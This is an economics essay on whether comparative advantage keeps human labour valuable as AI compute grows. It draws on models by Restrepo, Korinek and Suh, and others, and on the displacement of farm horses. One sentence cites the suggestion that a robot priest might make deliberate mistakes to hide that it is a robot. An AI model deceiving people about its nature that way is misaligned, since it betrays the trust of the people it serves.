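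Smith thinks human workers' pay could even rise. If AI raised output to $10 million per person, people might pay $2,000 to see a doctor or $300 for a haircut.

In the introduction to his 2026 repost, Smith writes that he had claimed only that good jobs for everyone were possible, though many readers took this as a promise. He says the outcome depends on a limit on the total amount of AI that doesn't also limit humans. A shortage of compute would be such a limit, since human brains don't run on it, but a shortage of energy wouldn't be, because humans need energy too.

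Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* makes the same argument with a master weaver in 19th-century Lancashire, who has limited time and so leaves winding bobbins to a slower apprentice. AI's limited compute corresponds to the weaver's limited time.

### When compute can be added at will

Suppose a unit of compute costs $10 an hour to supply. If the unit can earn $2,000 an hour as an engineer, investors will build more units as fast as they can. The new units take on progressively less valuable engineering work, then move into medicine, and competition pushes the price of a unit down towards $10 an hour. Once it gets there, a patient can hire the AI doctor for $10 an hour. Since the human doctor does a fifth as much medical work in that time, nobody has reason to pay her more than $2 an hour.

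If a unit of compute costs $10 an hour, and a human doctor can do a fifth of the medical work and a hundredth of the engineering that an AI does with it, medicine would pay her $2 an hour and engineering 10 cents. She has a comparative advantage in medicine, so society gets the most out of her as a doctor. But if she needs $5 an hour to live, she can't live on her wage unless a unit of compute costs at least $25 an hour.

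If prices fell as fast as costs, which Epoch AI reports fall 13-fold a year, a price of $2,000 would drop to $10 in about two years.

The doctor's $2 would be enough if everything she bought also became 100 times cheaper. Legal advice and films might become that cheap, but food and housing probably wouldn't, because they require land and energy as well as work.

### Whether demand can keep compute expensive

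Smith argues that no amount of compute would make comparative advantage irrelevant, in reply to the frequent objection that he underestimates how cheap compute will get. In his view, more AI makes society richer, and a richer society wants more from AI, which raises the value of AI's best uses. Diverting a unit of compute to medicine then means giving up more and more value elsewhere.

This works when the number of units is fixed. If the value of an hour's engineering then doubles to $4,000, so does the price of a unit. Matching the human doctor's hour with AI would take a fifth of a unit, or $800, so she could charge up to that much if patients valued her work that highly. But if anyone can supply another unit for $10 an hour, suppliers will meet the higher demand with more units until the price falls back to $10.

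Steven Byrnes, in *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, traces the disagreement to two principles, both with plenty of historical support. The first is that when the number of workers grows, wages may fall at first, but people find new things for the workers to do and labour keeps its value. The second is that when demand for a manufactured product grows, its price may rise at first, but factories expand and learn to make it more cheaply, which brings the price down. Digital minds are both workers and manufactured products, but Smith's reply applies only the first principle to them.

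The rise in chip rents during 2026 shows that demand can outrun supply for a while. Smith's case for a lasting shortage includes Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy prices have changed little over the same period, so he infers that something other than energy makes compute hard to produce. That seems right, but it doesn't show that compute will stay expensive. The price of computing fell enormously while factories were getting more expensive, because each new factory produced far more compute.

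Econlib accepts that human wages fall if compute becomes cheap enough, but expects physics to limit the fall. It calculates that chips can become only about 140 times denser before they reach the width of an atom. But the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024. Chips don't become 280 times denser in two years, so most of that fall must have come from elsewhere, such as better software, which the width of an atom doesn't limit. Even a 140-fold fall could lower wages too far, since it would take Smith's unit from $2,000 to about $14 and the human doctor's hour to less than $3.

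Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, gives a more precise condition for compute to keep its price. Suppose that solving a problem is worth $100 and AI solves 80% of the problems it attempts, so giving an AI a problem is worth $80 on average. Someone first has to turn a messy need into a clear task, find the data and arrange for someone to verify the result. If this preparation costs $50, entrepreneurs keep creating tasks until they have used up all the compute, and compute earns the remaining $30. If it costs $80 or more, they stop creating tasks. If there is then more compute than tasks, compute earns nothing, and if AI can also work without human help, everyone who knows less than the AI loses their job.

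Garicano concludes that humans will be displaced as horses were only if AI can work alone, compute exceeds the available tasks, and new tasks are too expensive to create. This is probably too reassuring, because his model lets the number of tasks grow but holds the amount of compute fixed. If new compute cost $10 per task to supply, builders would make a $20 profit on each task and keep building until electricity or another input became scarce. The model also guarantees only that wages stay above zero, and a wage of $2 would meet that condition.

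Garicano's example of radiology has little to do with comparative advantage. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, and by 2017 a model was beating radiologists on some tests, but in 2025 radiologists' pay and the demand for them were at record highs. Garicano attributes this to unusual cases and legal liability, which kept a person involved in every scan. Radiologists kept their jobs because AI couldn't do the whole job alone, whereas Smith assumes it can.

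David Deming, an economist at Harvard, defends the principle of comparative advantage even for superintelligent machines. He says he has a friendly disagreement with Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, about whether it still holds once AI is free and anyone can copy it without limit.

### A given number of workers on each side

Smith's venture capitalist hires a secretary because there is only one of him. Suppose his time is worth $1,000 an hour, he types twice as fast as the secretary, and the secretary earns $30 an hour. An hour of the secretary's typing would take him half an hour and cost him $500. Now suppose he is an upload whose copies cost $10 an hour to run and don't mind typing. A copy can do the same work for $5, so the secretary's wage has to fall below $5 an hour to compete.

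Ricardo had no reason to consider workers who can be copied, because countries can't copy theirs. A commenter on Tabarrok's *What about the horses* points out that, over the long run, a human needs an advantage large enough to make up for the extra cost of raising a person instead of copying an AI.

But a growing number of better workers isn't always bad for everyone else. If Freedonia's population grew a thousandfold, its people would compete to buy the few hot dogs that Sylvania makes. The price of a hot dog would rise towards 2.25 buns, and Sylvanians would be better off. They gain in this example because production requires only labour and the new Freedonians don't need any of Sylvania's land. When newcomers share an economy with the old workers, they also compete with them for places to live and for power.

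### No scarce input that both sides need

Suppose the land and energy needed to keep the human doctor alive for each hour she works could instead run a quarter of a unit of compute. At $2,000 a unit, an AI's owner could pay up to $500 for that land and energy. The doctor earns $200 an hour, so the owner can outbid her, even though she has a comparative advantage in medicine and compute is still expensive.

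Smith agrees that this could happen, and says it happened to horses. He also gives human examples. Agribusiness takes most of the water in the Colorado River, which has sometimes left nearby households short, and growing crops for export is thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s.

Smith expects governments to step in before people starve. In August 2026, in *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy*, he suggested either sharing the income from AI or reserving enough natural resources for humans. A legal limit on data centres would also create the shortage of compute that his argument depends on. New York halted data centre construction in July and Texas in August. But a limit in one place moves construction elsewhere, and Smith thinks a ban across the United States would damage an economy that currently depends on this construction for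 growth.

*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* objects that Smith has changed his argument at this point, from an economic reason why humans would keep their jobs to a political reason why nobody would let them starve. The objection is fair, although the political reason may still be a good one.

### Dealings that both sides can afford

Freedonia and Sylvania trade without spending time finding each other, agreeing on a price or checking the hot dogs. If arranging the trade took Freedonia more than an hour, it would be better off making its own hot dogs.

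People who doubt that AI would bother to trade with humans often point out that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023) replied that ants could do plenty of work worth paying for, such as cleaning pipes, chasing pests off crops and carrying glue into cracks. Based on how fast meat ants strip a carcass, she estimated that a colony of a million ants can move about 70 grams a day, probably more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. She also estimated that the colony eats 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost about $3 as sugar, and guessed that $5 would be enough to lure it away from foraging, compared with the roughly $35 an hour that a human cleaner charges.

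Grace thinks this trade doesn't happen because we can't communicate with ants. We can't tell them what we want or that we would give them something in return, and they may lack the memory to keep a promise for five minutes. If ants understood that they would get a plate of honey in the garden for leaving the house, both sides would gain. AI can already talk to humans, so she thinks the comparison fails in the most important respect.

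Grace also sees two weaknesses in her reply. Ants can do many things that humans can't, whereas AI may eventually do everything that humans can. And someone might say that being unable to communicate is just one way of being useless, in which case the treatment of ants still shows what happens to the useless and powerless. Her argument shows that a huge gap in power and intelligence doesn't rule out trade. But trade must also be worth the effort and resources it takes, and being able to talk doesn't guarantee that.

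*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* argues that an AI could often finish a job in less time than it takes to explain the job to a person. Suppose an AI manager spends six minutes briefing the human doctor and checking her work for each hour she works. If compute costs $2,000 an hour, those six minutes cost $200, which is the full value of what she produces in that hour. The compute shortage keeps AI out of her job, but it also makes her expensive to manage. This matters much less if patients book her directly and no AI is involved.

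Human mistakes can also waste valuable materials. If a job uses $1,000 of materials, and a human ruins them 6% of the time while an AI ruins them 1% of the time, hiring the human costs an extra $50 on average. If the human's work is otherwise worth $40, the employer loses an average of $10 even before paying a wage. A commenter on *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* gives the example of a toddler who offers to cook dinner using $77 of ingredients, which would probably be a bad deal however low the wage.

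One reader of *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* defended Smith by saying that AIs would be busy with fusion and curing diseases, so people would accept lower-quality human work because AI was too expensive. That answer works if humans are only slower or somewhat worse, but not if their mistakes destroy more than their work produces or if supervising them uses up the same expensive AI.

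Handing work back and forth between humans and AI adds to production costs even when every handoff goes smoothly. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) proves that the steps before and after a given step can make it cheapest to give that step to AI, however large the human's advantage at it.

Suppose a contract takes three steps. AI gets each step right 90% of the time, and a human needs ten minutes to check its work. Having AI do a single step then takes about 11 minutes of human time, counting repeats after failures. The human can do the middle step by hand in six minutes, so that step, considered alone, should go to the human. With AI doing the other two, the contract takes about 28 minutes of human time. But if AI does all three steps in a row and the human checks only the final result, the AI succeeds 73% of the time and the contract takes about 14 minutes of human time. Even a human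 who could do the middle step instantly would save time by leaving it to the AI, because doing it by hand means checking the AI's work twice.

### Security of person and property

Ricardo's result compares trading with being left alone. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that horses could never choose between the two, since they didn't own themselves and couldn't refuse to work. In the article's example, a dictator of England conquers Portugal. He would still want the Portuguese to make whatever they are relatively best at, but he would decide how much of it they kept.

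A conqueror could use comparative advantage to assign work just as well as a trader could. Comparative advantage protects the weaker side only if that side can refuse to trade and keep what it already has. Yudkowsky similarly objects that the arithmetic assumes everyone's labour will continue to exist. A stronger party might gain more by taking the other's land than by buying its goods.

### Tabarrok's case that labour keeps its value

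Tabarrok (2025), in *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, argued that human work would keep some value even if machines could do any human task. Part of his evidence was that the wages of the least skilled workers have risen over the past few centuries, even as they faced ever more competition from people who are better than them at everything. He first attributed this to comparative advantage. A month later, in *What About The Horses?* (2025), he wrote that comparative advantage wasn't the main reason, and that wages had risen mostly because technology and investment grew faster than the number of workers.

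Tabarrok's follow-up answers critics who had asked why comparative advantage didn't save horses. Some of them, including Matthew Barnett, who wrote a forecast for Epoch AI, accepted that human work would be worth something but thought it might be worth less than the cost of staying alive.

Tabarrok replies that engines were about 100 times better than horses at everything horses did, while AI's lead over humans varies from task to task. An AI might do the work of 1,000 software engineers but only two economists. Extra AI raises what a human can produce, because a human who takes on some economics frees AI to write software. He notes that even workers with and without college degrees are far from interchangeable, so AIs and humans are unlikely to be interchangeable either. But he accepts that wages could fall if AI makes the things humans produce so plentiful that their prices drop faster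 than human output rises.

A LessWrong commenter raised the most direct objection, asking what happens when an AI needs 10 watts and a human needs 100. If the AI is 1,000 times as good as the human at programming and twice as good at economics, economics is the human's best option. But the AI can do one human economist's work for 5 watts, so if power is the main expense, the human would have to work for a twentieth of what it takes to stay alive. The AI's uneven lead determines which job is the human's best option, but the human can earn a living at that job only if the AI's lead in it is small or the AI is expensive.

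Tabarrok's second argument is that technology makes humans more productive. Farmers still earn a good living even though food has become much cheaper, because a farmer can drive a tractor and a horse can't. But this difference helps humans much less if AI can drive the tractor too, since better tools then raise the output of both humans and AI and leave AI just as far ahead.

His third argument is that humans own the AIs and will spend much of the resulting wealth on things that humans make. People who got richer because of cars and tractors didn't spend the extra money on anything horses could provide. The commenter who raised the 10-watt AI granted that this argument would still hold even if robots could look and feel exactly like humans and do everything better. People could still pay extra for a human, or bar AI from some professions. But another commenter doubted that humans would keep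 owning the AIs.

Tabarrok would worry if robots improved quickly while AI's intelligence stalled, so that robots replaced many workers without producing much new technology or wealth. He would also worry if people spent most of their money on status goods in virtual reality that only AI can make. He considers both scenarios unlikely.

In *You are not a horse*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) defends the third argument by calculating how much human work would survive. Suppose AI takes over 85% of the economy completely, and the other 15% of spending goes to things like elder care, live performance and skilled trades. If at least 30% of that money pays for human work, humans still receive at least 4.5% of all spending. Workers in rich countries now receive roughly 60% of output, so if their share fell to 4.5%, output would have to grow about 13-fold to keep their total pay from falling.

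Whether the 15% is realistic depends on what rich people want. According to research Albrecht cites, rising incomes, rather than changing prices, account for over three quarters of the historical shift from farming to manufacturing to services. In an experiment he describes, people valued a human-made artwork 44% more when others couldn't have it, compared with 21% more for an AI-made one. This suggests that some demand for human work would last, though a taste for exclusive art is weak evidence about whether people will prefer humans for services such as roof repair.

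Albrecht takes Phil Trammell's opposing argument seriously. Trammell expects an endless supply of new AI-made products to reduce the share of spending that goes to human services, just as new drinks cut the original Coca-Cola's share of the American soft drink market from half to less than a fifth. If spending on human services fell from 15% of the total to 1.5%, the humans' share would drop to 0.45%, and output would have to grow about 130-fold to keep their pay where it is.

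## Human wages when computers can do all work

Comparative advantage guarantees only that human work is worth something. To find out how much, Restrepo, an economist at Yale University, models an economy where the amount of compute keeps growing and computers can do every job, using robots for physical work. In his model, average wages end up higher than they were before computers existed, but labour's share of income falls to zero.

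### What a worker is worth in compute

In the model, humans and computers can both do any kind of work, and their contributions add up:

work done = hours of human work + compute / *α*

Here *α* is the amount of compute needed to do an hour of human work. It varies by kind of work and is infinite for work that nobody knows how to automate. Restrepo defines AGI as knowing how to do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute, whether or not using the compute that way is worthwhile. He also assumes constant returns to scale, so doubling the amount of every kind of work doubles output.

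Suppose an economy has only two kinds of work, nursing and drafting contracts. It takes one unit of compute to replace an hour of human drafting and four units to replace an hour of human nursing. 100 people can do either job, and each works one hour. Output is $60 × √(hours of drafting × hours of nursing), so more of one kind of work makes the other more valuable.

| Units of compute | Who does the work | Output | Hourly wage | Labour's share |
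|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Humans do both jobs | $3,000 | $30 | 100% |
| 100 | Computers draft, humans nurse | $6,000 | $30 | 50% |
| 400 | Computers draft, humans nurse | $12,000 | $60 | 50% |
| 1,000 | Computers draft, both nurse | $21,000 | $60 | 29% |
| 10,000 | Computers draft, both nurse | $156,000 | $60 | 4% |

As compute grows from 100 to 400 units, it produces more contracts, which makes nurses more valuable and doubles their wage. Beyond 400 units, contracts are so plentiful that some of the compute is better used for nursing, and the wage stops rising.

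From then on, an hour of human nursing frees four units of compute for other work. With 1,000 units, the 100 nurses do work that would otherwise take another 400, so the economy produces as much as one with 1,400 units and no humans. Output is highest when the 1,400 units are split evenly, with half doing 700 hours of drafting and half doing 175 hours of nursing. Output is then $60 × √(700 × 175) = $21,000, or $15 per unit. Because returns are constant, doubling the total to 2,800 units would double output and leave output per unit at $15.

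People earn most in the job where they save the most compute. Restrepo calls the amount they save there their compute-equivalent units, or CEU. If *Q* is the amount of compute, *H* is the hours of human work and *A* is the output per unit of compute, then:

*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + *CEU* × *H*)

wage = *A* × *CEU*

When compute can do both jobs, it can replace human work at a fixed rate, even though each job makes the other more valuable. One more nurse adds as much work as four more units of compute at $15 each, so a nurse earns $60. Nobody would pay her more when compute can do the same work for $60, and an employer who paid less would lose her to a rival.

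In the earlier example of the AI doctor, builders kept adding compute until its price fell to the $10 it cost to supply, which lowered the human doctor's wage. In Restrepo's model, the price stops falling at *A* because computers can expand every kind of work together, so nothing else becomes scarce and each extra unit adds as much output as the last. If builders can supply a unit for less than $15, investors receive the difference as a higher return, and building continues.

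The wage rises from $30 to $60 only because humans have a comparative advantage in nursing. If an hour of nursing also took one unit of compute, the wage would stay at $30 no matter how much compute there was.

### Why computers don't leave nursing to humans

Between 100 and 400 units of compute, computers do only drafting and leave all the nursing to humans, as Ricardo's principle seems to imply they should. With 10,000 units, this division would produce 10,000 hours of drafting and only 100 of nursing, and output would be $60,000, compared with $156,000 if computers also did some nursing. In *We Wont Be Missed*, a set of slides on the model, Restrepo asks what good a world with plenty of bread and no wine would be.

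Restrepo notes that Ricardo's original example requires only one of the two countries to specialise completely. If one country is large enough, it makes both goods, and its own costs set their relative price. Here humans are the small country, and they all work as nurses. An hour of nursing costs four times as much as an hour of drafting because computers' costs for the two are in that ratio. This is the highest price for nursing that trade can offer humans.

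The argument applies to what Restrepo calls *bottleneck* work. If output kept growing without more of this work, the value of each hour of it would grow without limit. He suggests science, national security, and the production of food and energy as likely examples. If computers did none of one kind of bottleneck work, its value would rise until using compute for it became worthwhile, so computers eventually do some of every kind.

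*Supplementary* work is work the economy can keep growing without, and its value stays limited. Restrepo's examples include crafts, hospitality, design and possibly academic economics. Humans may keep some of it to themselves, but only because it pays too little to be worth automating. If replacing an hour of human acting on stage takes $60 of compute, and actors earn $40 an hour, theatres will keep hiring humans. They would switch to AI if actors' pay rose above $60, so supplementary work can provide steady jobs but not ever-rising wages.

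The headline of Lichtenberg (2026), *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, makes a stronger claim than Restrepo's model supports. Restrepo raises the possibility that much of today's work is supplementary, but the model does not determine how much.

### Higher wages and a vanishing share

Once computers do some of every kind of work, labour's share of income is the compute that humans are worth, divided by the total:

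labour's share = (*CEU* × *H*) / (*Q* + *CEU* × *H*)

If it takes 10^16 FLOP/s to replace a person, the lower of Restrepo's two figures for the human brain, the world's 8 billion people are equivalent to 8 × 10^25 FLOP/s. If computers provide 10^28 FLOP/s, humans would earn about 0.8% of all income. At Restrepo's higher figure of 10^18 FLOP/s per person, they would earn 44%.

Restrepo cites an estimate that all of today's computers have a combined capacity of 10^21 FLOP/s. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running AI models grows 3.4-fold a year. If total capacity grew at that rate, it would reach 10^28 FLOP/s in about 13 years. Restrepo also cites a long-run limit of 10^54 FLOP/s, at which labour's share of income would be too small to matter.

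The brain's computing power is only a stand-in for the compute an AI would need to do a person's work. If AI software could replace a person with 10^11 FLOP/s, the lowest of Sotala's figures, labour's share would be less than a ten-millionth when total compute is 10^28 FLOP/s. Wages wouldn't necessarily be lower, though. If better software halves the compute needed for every kind of work, a worker is worth half as many units of compute, but each unit produces twice as much, so the worker earns the same.

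If labour's share fell from 60% to 0.8%, total pay would still rise as long as output grew more than 75-fold.

To prove that average wages rise, Restrepo imagines sending a small, representative group of workers to a zone without AGI, where they work exactly as people did before computers. With constant returns to scale, their output per person would equal the old average wage. The rest of the economy would lose output equal to their current wages. If the old average wage were higher than the new one, the move would raise total output, but a competitive economy already produces as much as possible. The new average wage must therefore be at least as high as the old one.

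Some people can still lose. If half of the 100 people could only draft and the other half could only nurse, everyone would earn $30 without computers. With plenty of compute, nurses would earn $60 and drafters $15. The average wage would rise to $37.50, but drafters would earn half as much as before.

In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, wages can rise while labour's share of income falls. Both outcomes depend on how readily firms switch from workers to AI. Labour's share falls if firms use over 1% more AI per worker when the price of AI drops 1% relative to wages. Wages fall only if the increase is more than about 3%.

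### Wages can rise and then collapse

Restrepo's proof compares the future with an economy that has no computers. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) write in *Discussion*, a formal reply to his paper, that it is unclear whether workers would gain if today's partial automation became full automation.

Automating a job can raise total output while lowering the wages of people who do that job. Suppose there are 10,000 units of compute, but nobody yet knows how to make computers nurse. Contracts are extremely plentiful, nurses are scarce, and a nurse earns $300 an hour. Once computers can nurse, output rises from $60,000 to $156,000 and the wage drops to $60. Nurses still earn twice what they would without computers, but only a fifth of what they earned before nursing was automated.

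Restrepo expects sudden drops like this if compute is plentiful and a lack of know-how holds automation back. If a lack of compute holds it back instead, computers take over each job only once there is enough compute to make that worthwhile, as in the table, and total wages rise throughout. Lichtenberg thinks the present looks more like the first case, in which workers whose jobs are hard to automate earn large but temporary premiums. He points out that construction workers on data centres earn about 32% more than those on other sites. But that premium could simply reflect a building boom, and the rise in chip rents during 2026 suggests compute is scarce too.

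Korinek and Suh (*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, 2024) find that wages can collapse even before machines can do everything. In their model, work consists of small tasks, and machines first take over those that need the least computation. Each takeover frees scarce workers for other tasks, which raises output and tends to raise wages. But it also crowds workers into fewer tasks, where each extra worker adds less, and this tends to lower wages. The second effect becomes stronger than the first as automation nears completion.

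In one of their examples, there is ten times as much capital as labour, and doing more of one task does little to make up for a shortage of another. Wages rise to almost seven times their starting level by the time machines can do about 83% of tasks, then fall back to that starting level by the time machines can do 91%. Only humans can do the remaining 9%, but so many people compete to do it that an extra worker adds no more to output than an extra machine.

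Investment postpones the collapse in wages by adding capital. With 100 times as much capital as labour, wages wouldn't fall to their lowest level until machines could do 99% of tasks. Wages therefore depend on how fast automation advances relative to investment, and Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios for this.

| Scenario | When machines can do every task | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Never; they take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise roughly in line with output, which grows 2% a year |
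| Baseline AGI | After 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | After 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Never, but they take over many tasks quickly | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

In Korinek and Suh's two AGI scenarios, output eventually grows by 18% a year, but the wage ends at about 36% of its starting level. A worker who earned $30 an hour would earn less than $11. This is consistent with Restrepo's proof, because the worker would earn the same if machines couldn't do any of the work. Korinek and Suh assume that machines are equally good at every task they can do. Humans therefore have no comparative advantage, and full automation removes all the wage gains from partial automation.

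*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) finds that labour income can survive even as the fraction of tasks that need humans shrinks towards zero, but only if better tools or more capital raise the value of the remaining human work fast enough.

Wages could also recover after full automation if computers do research. Restrepo extends his model so that technology improves at the growth rate of compute divided by a number *β*, which is larger if new ideas get harder to find more quickly. Each unit of compute then produces more every year, and so does each worker. If compute grows by 20% a year and *β* is 2, wages grow by 10% a year and output by 30%, so labour's share of output still goes to zero.

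Korinek and Suh find that automated research could make wages and output grow faster and faster, without limit. Their result is more extreme than Restrepo's because, in their model, extra output pays for more machines, which then do more research. Restrepo rules out this feedback by assuming that compute grows at a fixed rate.

A government could instead protect wages by slowing automation. In the baseline AGI scenario, Korinek and Suh calculate that a government trying to maximise wage growth would start doing this in year 14. Wages would then keep growing instead of collapsing, but the economy would eventually produce only a tiny fraction of what it could have.

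### When something else is scarce

Restrepo acknowledges that his proof fails if production also requires something that people can't make more of. For example, the workers in the zone without AGI need farmland, and the owners of computers might outbid them for it. This is the main reason his result differs from Barnett's. Barnett's forecast that wages could fall below subsistence relies on doubling everything except land.

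Korinek and Suh add a fixed factor, such as minerals, to their model. Adding machines after full automation now lowers wages, as in the earlier land example. The fixed factor also discourages investment, so automation outpaces capital accumulation much sooner. If the fixed factor earns 10% of output, wages peak after about 10 years even in the business-as-usual scenario, and after 25 years a worker earns no more than a machine.

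Restrepo replies that AGI would help people get more use out of land and find more energy. He also argues that even if wages fell, the total of wages and land rents would still rise, though this would help only workers who own some land. Thompson and colleagues consider constant returns a strong assumption, because Restrepo's results hold only if AI replaces scarce materials, space and energy as well as workers.

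An input in fixed supply, such as land, holds down wages but may keep labour's share of income above zero. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that full automation would probably make inequality grow without end. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that labour's share reaches zero only under extreme conditions. Unless machines are perfect substitutes for workers, capital would have to grow forever for that to happen, so it would have to keep earning more than savers demand, perhaps 3% to 5% a year after depreciation. Returns could fall below that if land or energy ran short, or if rapid progress made expensive hardware obsolete within a year or two.

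In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income falls towards zero only because compute never stops growing. If compute stopped at 10^26 FLOP/s, and matching one person's work took 10^16 FLOP/s, people would receive 44% of what labour and compute earn together. Thompson and colleagues think a slowdown in compute growth is plausible. They cite figures showing that the performance per dollar of ordinary processors improved by 48% a year from 1994 to 2004 but by only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. Graphics chips kept improving for longer, and better software can make up for slower hardware.

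Albrecht also writes that labour would be worthless if machines were perfect substitutes for it. Restrepo's model is a counterexample. In that model, if four units of compute can perfectly replace a nurse, her work is still worth four units of compute.

### If physical work takes far more compute

Moravec's paradox is the observation that some tasks that are easy for humans, such as walking across a cluttered room, take a great deal of computation, while some that are harder for humans, such as arithmetic, take little. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, Bara (2025) asks how workers would be affected if physical tasks took vastly more compute than mental ones.

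In Bara's example, mental and physical work each account for half of output, and an hour of physical work takes 10 million times as much compute as an hour of mental work. Compute grows by about 22% a year, so computers can do all the mental work after 11.5 years and all the physical work after 92. Labour's share falls from 100% to about 50%, stays there for decades, and then drops to zero.

The dates are unreliable because Bara mixes up units. He puts the world's AI capacity at 10^22 operations per second, but the example allows only 10^22 operations per year. The example also covers only about 500,000 full-time workers. If it used the correct yearly capacity and included all 3.5 billion of the world's workers, computers could take over the physical work after about 50 years at Bara's growth rate, or after about eight years if capacity grew 3.4-fold a year.

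Restrepo's model already lets the compute requirement differ between jobs, and a higher requirement raises workers' pay. If replacing an hour of nursing took 400 units of compute instead of four, computers wouldn't start nursing until there were 40,000 units, and the wage would level off at $600 instead of $60. But labour's share of income would still go to zero eventually. To keep it above zero, Bara has to assume that compute stops growing or that robots can never do some essential physical task. If such tasks always accounted for half of spending, labour would keep half of all income.

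### Work that only a human can do

Services that customers will accept only from a human have the same effect as physical tasks that robots can never do. Suppose patients refuse to let computers nurse them. Nurses would earn $300 an hour with 10,000 units of compute and $3,000 an hour with a million. Labour would always receive half of all income, because people in this example spend half their money on nursing. If they spent 5% on human services, labour would receive 5%.

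Trammell argues in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* that labour's share of income need not vanish even if machines can do everything humans can, because for some goods part of what people want is that a human provided them. The usual argument that it must vanish is that if such machines greatly outnumber humans, their owners will earn more than workers, just as non-Italians together earn more than Italians. But Italians could earn a large share of the world's income if everyone wanted something that only an Italian could supply.

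Restrepo doubts that much work is like this. He argues that enough compute could make up for the lack of a human touch. An AI therapist might imitate the best therapists in the world, know the patient perfectly, and be available at any hour. If patients would accept that, a human therapist could be replaced, though at great expense, and this possibility limits the therapist's wage. Thompson and colleagues reply that compute can't make up for the lack of a human in sport, where people value human struggle and achievement.

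Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, lists eight reasons why people might still pay for human work after AGI. He expects four of them to fade as technology and attitudes change:

- It takes time to build and distribute the machines.
- Some jobs depend on knowledge that nobody has written down.
- Customers don't yet trust AI.
- The law requires a human for some jobs, such as judge.

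The other four might last longer. People may want a genuine connection with a therapist or childminder, human athletes and artists to identify with, clergy who they believe have souls, and human judgement about what AI should value. But Korinek expects some of these to weaken too as AI improves. He and Suh point out that a robot priest might understand people better than a human priest, and might make deliberate mistakes to hide that it was a robot.

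The economist Alex Imas is more hopeful in *What will be scarce?*. Imas expects AI to push workers into a "relational sector" of goods and services whose value depends on who provides them, much as earlier technology moved workers from farms to factories and offices. Fortune (2026) describes an experiment by Imas and a colleague in which people would pay roughly twice as much for a product after learning that others, chosen at random, couldn't buy it. In follow-up work, as in the art experiment that Albrecht cites, the premium was much smaller if AI had helped make the product. These results don't show what fraction of a much larger income people would spend on human services, and that fraction determines labour's share.

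Even if a large fraction of spending went to human work, most workers might not benefit. Restrepo argues in his slides that cultural work could provide growing wages for only a few people. If most of the money went to star footballers and musicians, everyone else would still earn no more than the cost of the compute that could replace them.

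## Competition for land and energy

A worker can keep her job and still go hungry if computers make the land that grows her food too expensive. The most that anyone can afford to pay for land is:

highest affordable rent per hectare = (value of output − all other costs) / hectares used

Suppose a hectare of vegetables sells for $9,000 a year and costs $7,000 to grow, while a solar farm on the same field would sell $30,000 of electricity a year and cost $25,000 to run. The grower can pay up to $2,000 in rent and the solar company up to $5,000, so the landlord chooses the solar company. The grower could match the solar company's $5,000 only if buyers paid a third more for the vegetables.

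Electricity works the same way, with kilowatt-hours in place of hectares. An H100 that rents for $2.74 an hour and uses a kilowatt earns $2.74 per kilowatt-hour. Its owner would keep it running until electricity cost nearly that much, about 27 times the 10 cents assumed earlier. An investor buying a new card also has to recover the card's cost, roughly $1.30 an hour, but could still pay up to $1.44 per kilowatt-hour, minus upkeep, a price at which few households could heat their homes.

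### America's working horses

American farms had 26.7 million horses and mules in 1918 and fewer than 3 million working animals in 1960. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, estimate that feeding a mature farm horse for a year took about three acres (1.2 hectares) of cropland. Feed for horses and mules used 93 million acres in 1915, when those on farms alone ate the output of more than a fifth of all harvested cropland. By 1960 it used only 5 million acres. Farmers used the freed cropland to grow food and fibre for people, and most of the 80 million acres of horse pasture went to dairy cows and beef cattle.

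Tractors replaced the horses, increasing from about a million in 1929 to over 4.5 million in 1960, when they supplied 97% of the pulling power on farms. Total power had risen more than fourfold since 1910, on roughly the same area of crops, to 89 million horsepower. Supplying that much power with animals, at about one horsepower each, would have taken some 270 million acres of feed at the old yields, or three quarters of all harvested cropland. Tractors ran on oil, so they needed no cropland for fuel.

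Demand for working horses had survived earlier machines. *Learning more from horse employment history* reports that railways cut the daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 to one in about three years. But passengers and goods still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Railways replaced horses on routes between towns but created more local work for them. The petrol engine eventually took over nearly all of their work, though this took decades, partly because early tractors couldn't work among growing crops. In 1940, more than half of American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor.

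The article also gives an example of why comparative advantage didn't help horses. A horse can plough one acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles, and a tractor can plough five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The horse is relatively better at ploughing, and each acre it ploughs frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles. If hauling earns 10 cents a ton-mile, the horse's work is worth $1 a day. A farmer who has to spend $1.50 a day to keep the horse is better off without it.

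Hay prices halved between 1910 and 1930, but horses were still displaced. They also needed stables, vets and people's time. Olmstead and Rhode report that farmers spent 792 million hours caring for horses in 1944, or roughly 60 hours per animal. Smith similarly thinks that human labour and city land for stables mattered more than feed. If the same applies to humans, AI could make food cheaper and still leave people unable to afford housing and energy.

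Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, cites a study from the American South in which the operating cost of some jobs was as little as half as much with tractors as with mules. Federally inspected plants slaughtered 6% of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940 and 49% in 1956, mostly for dog and cat food.

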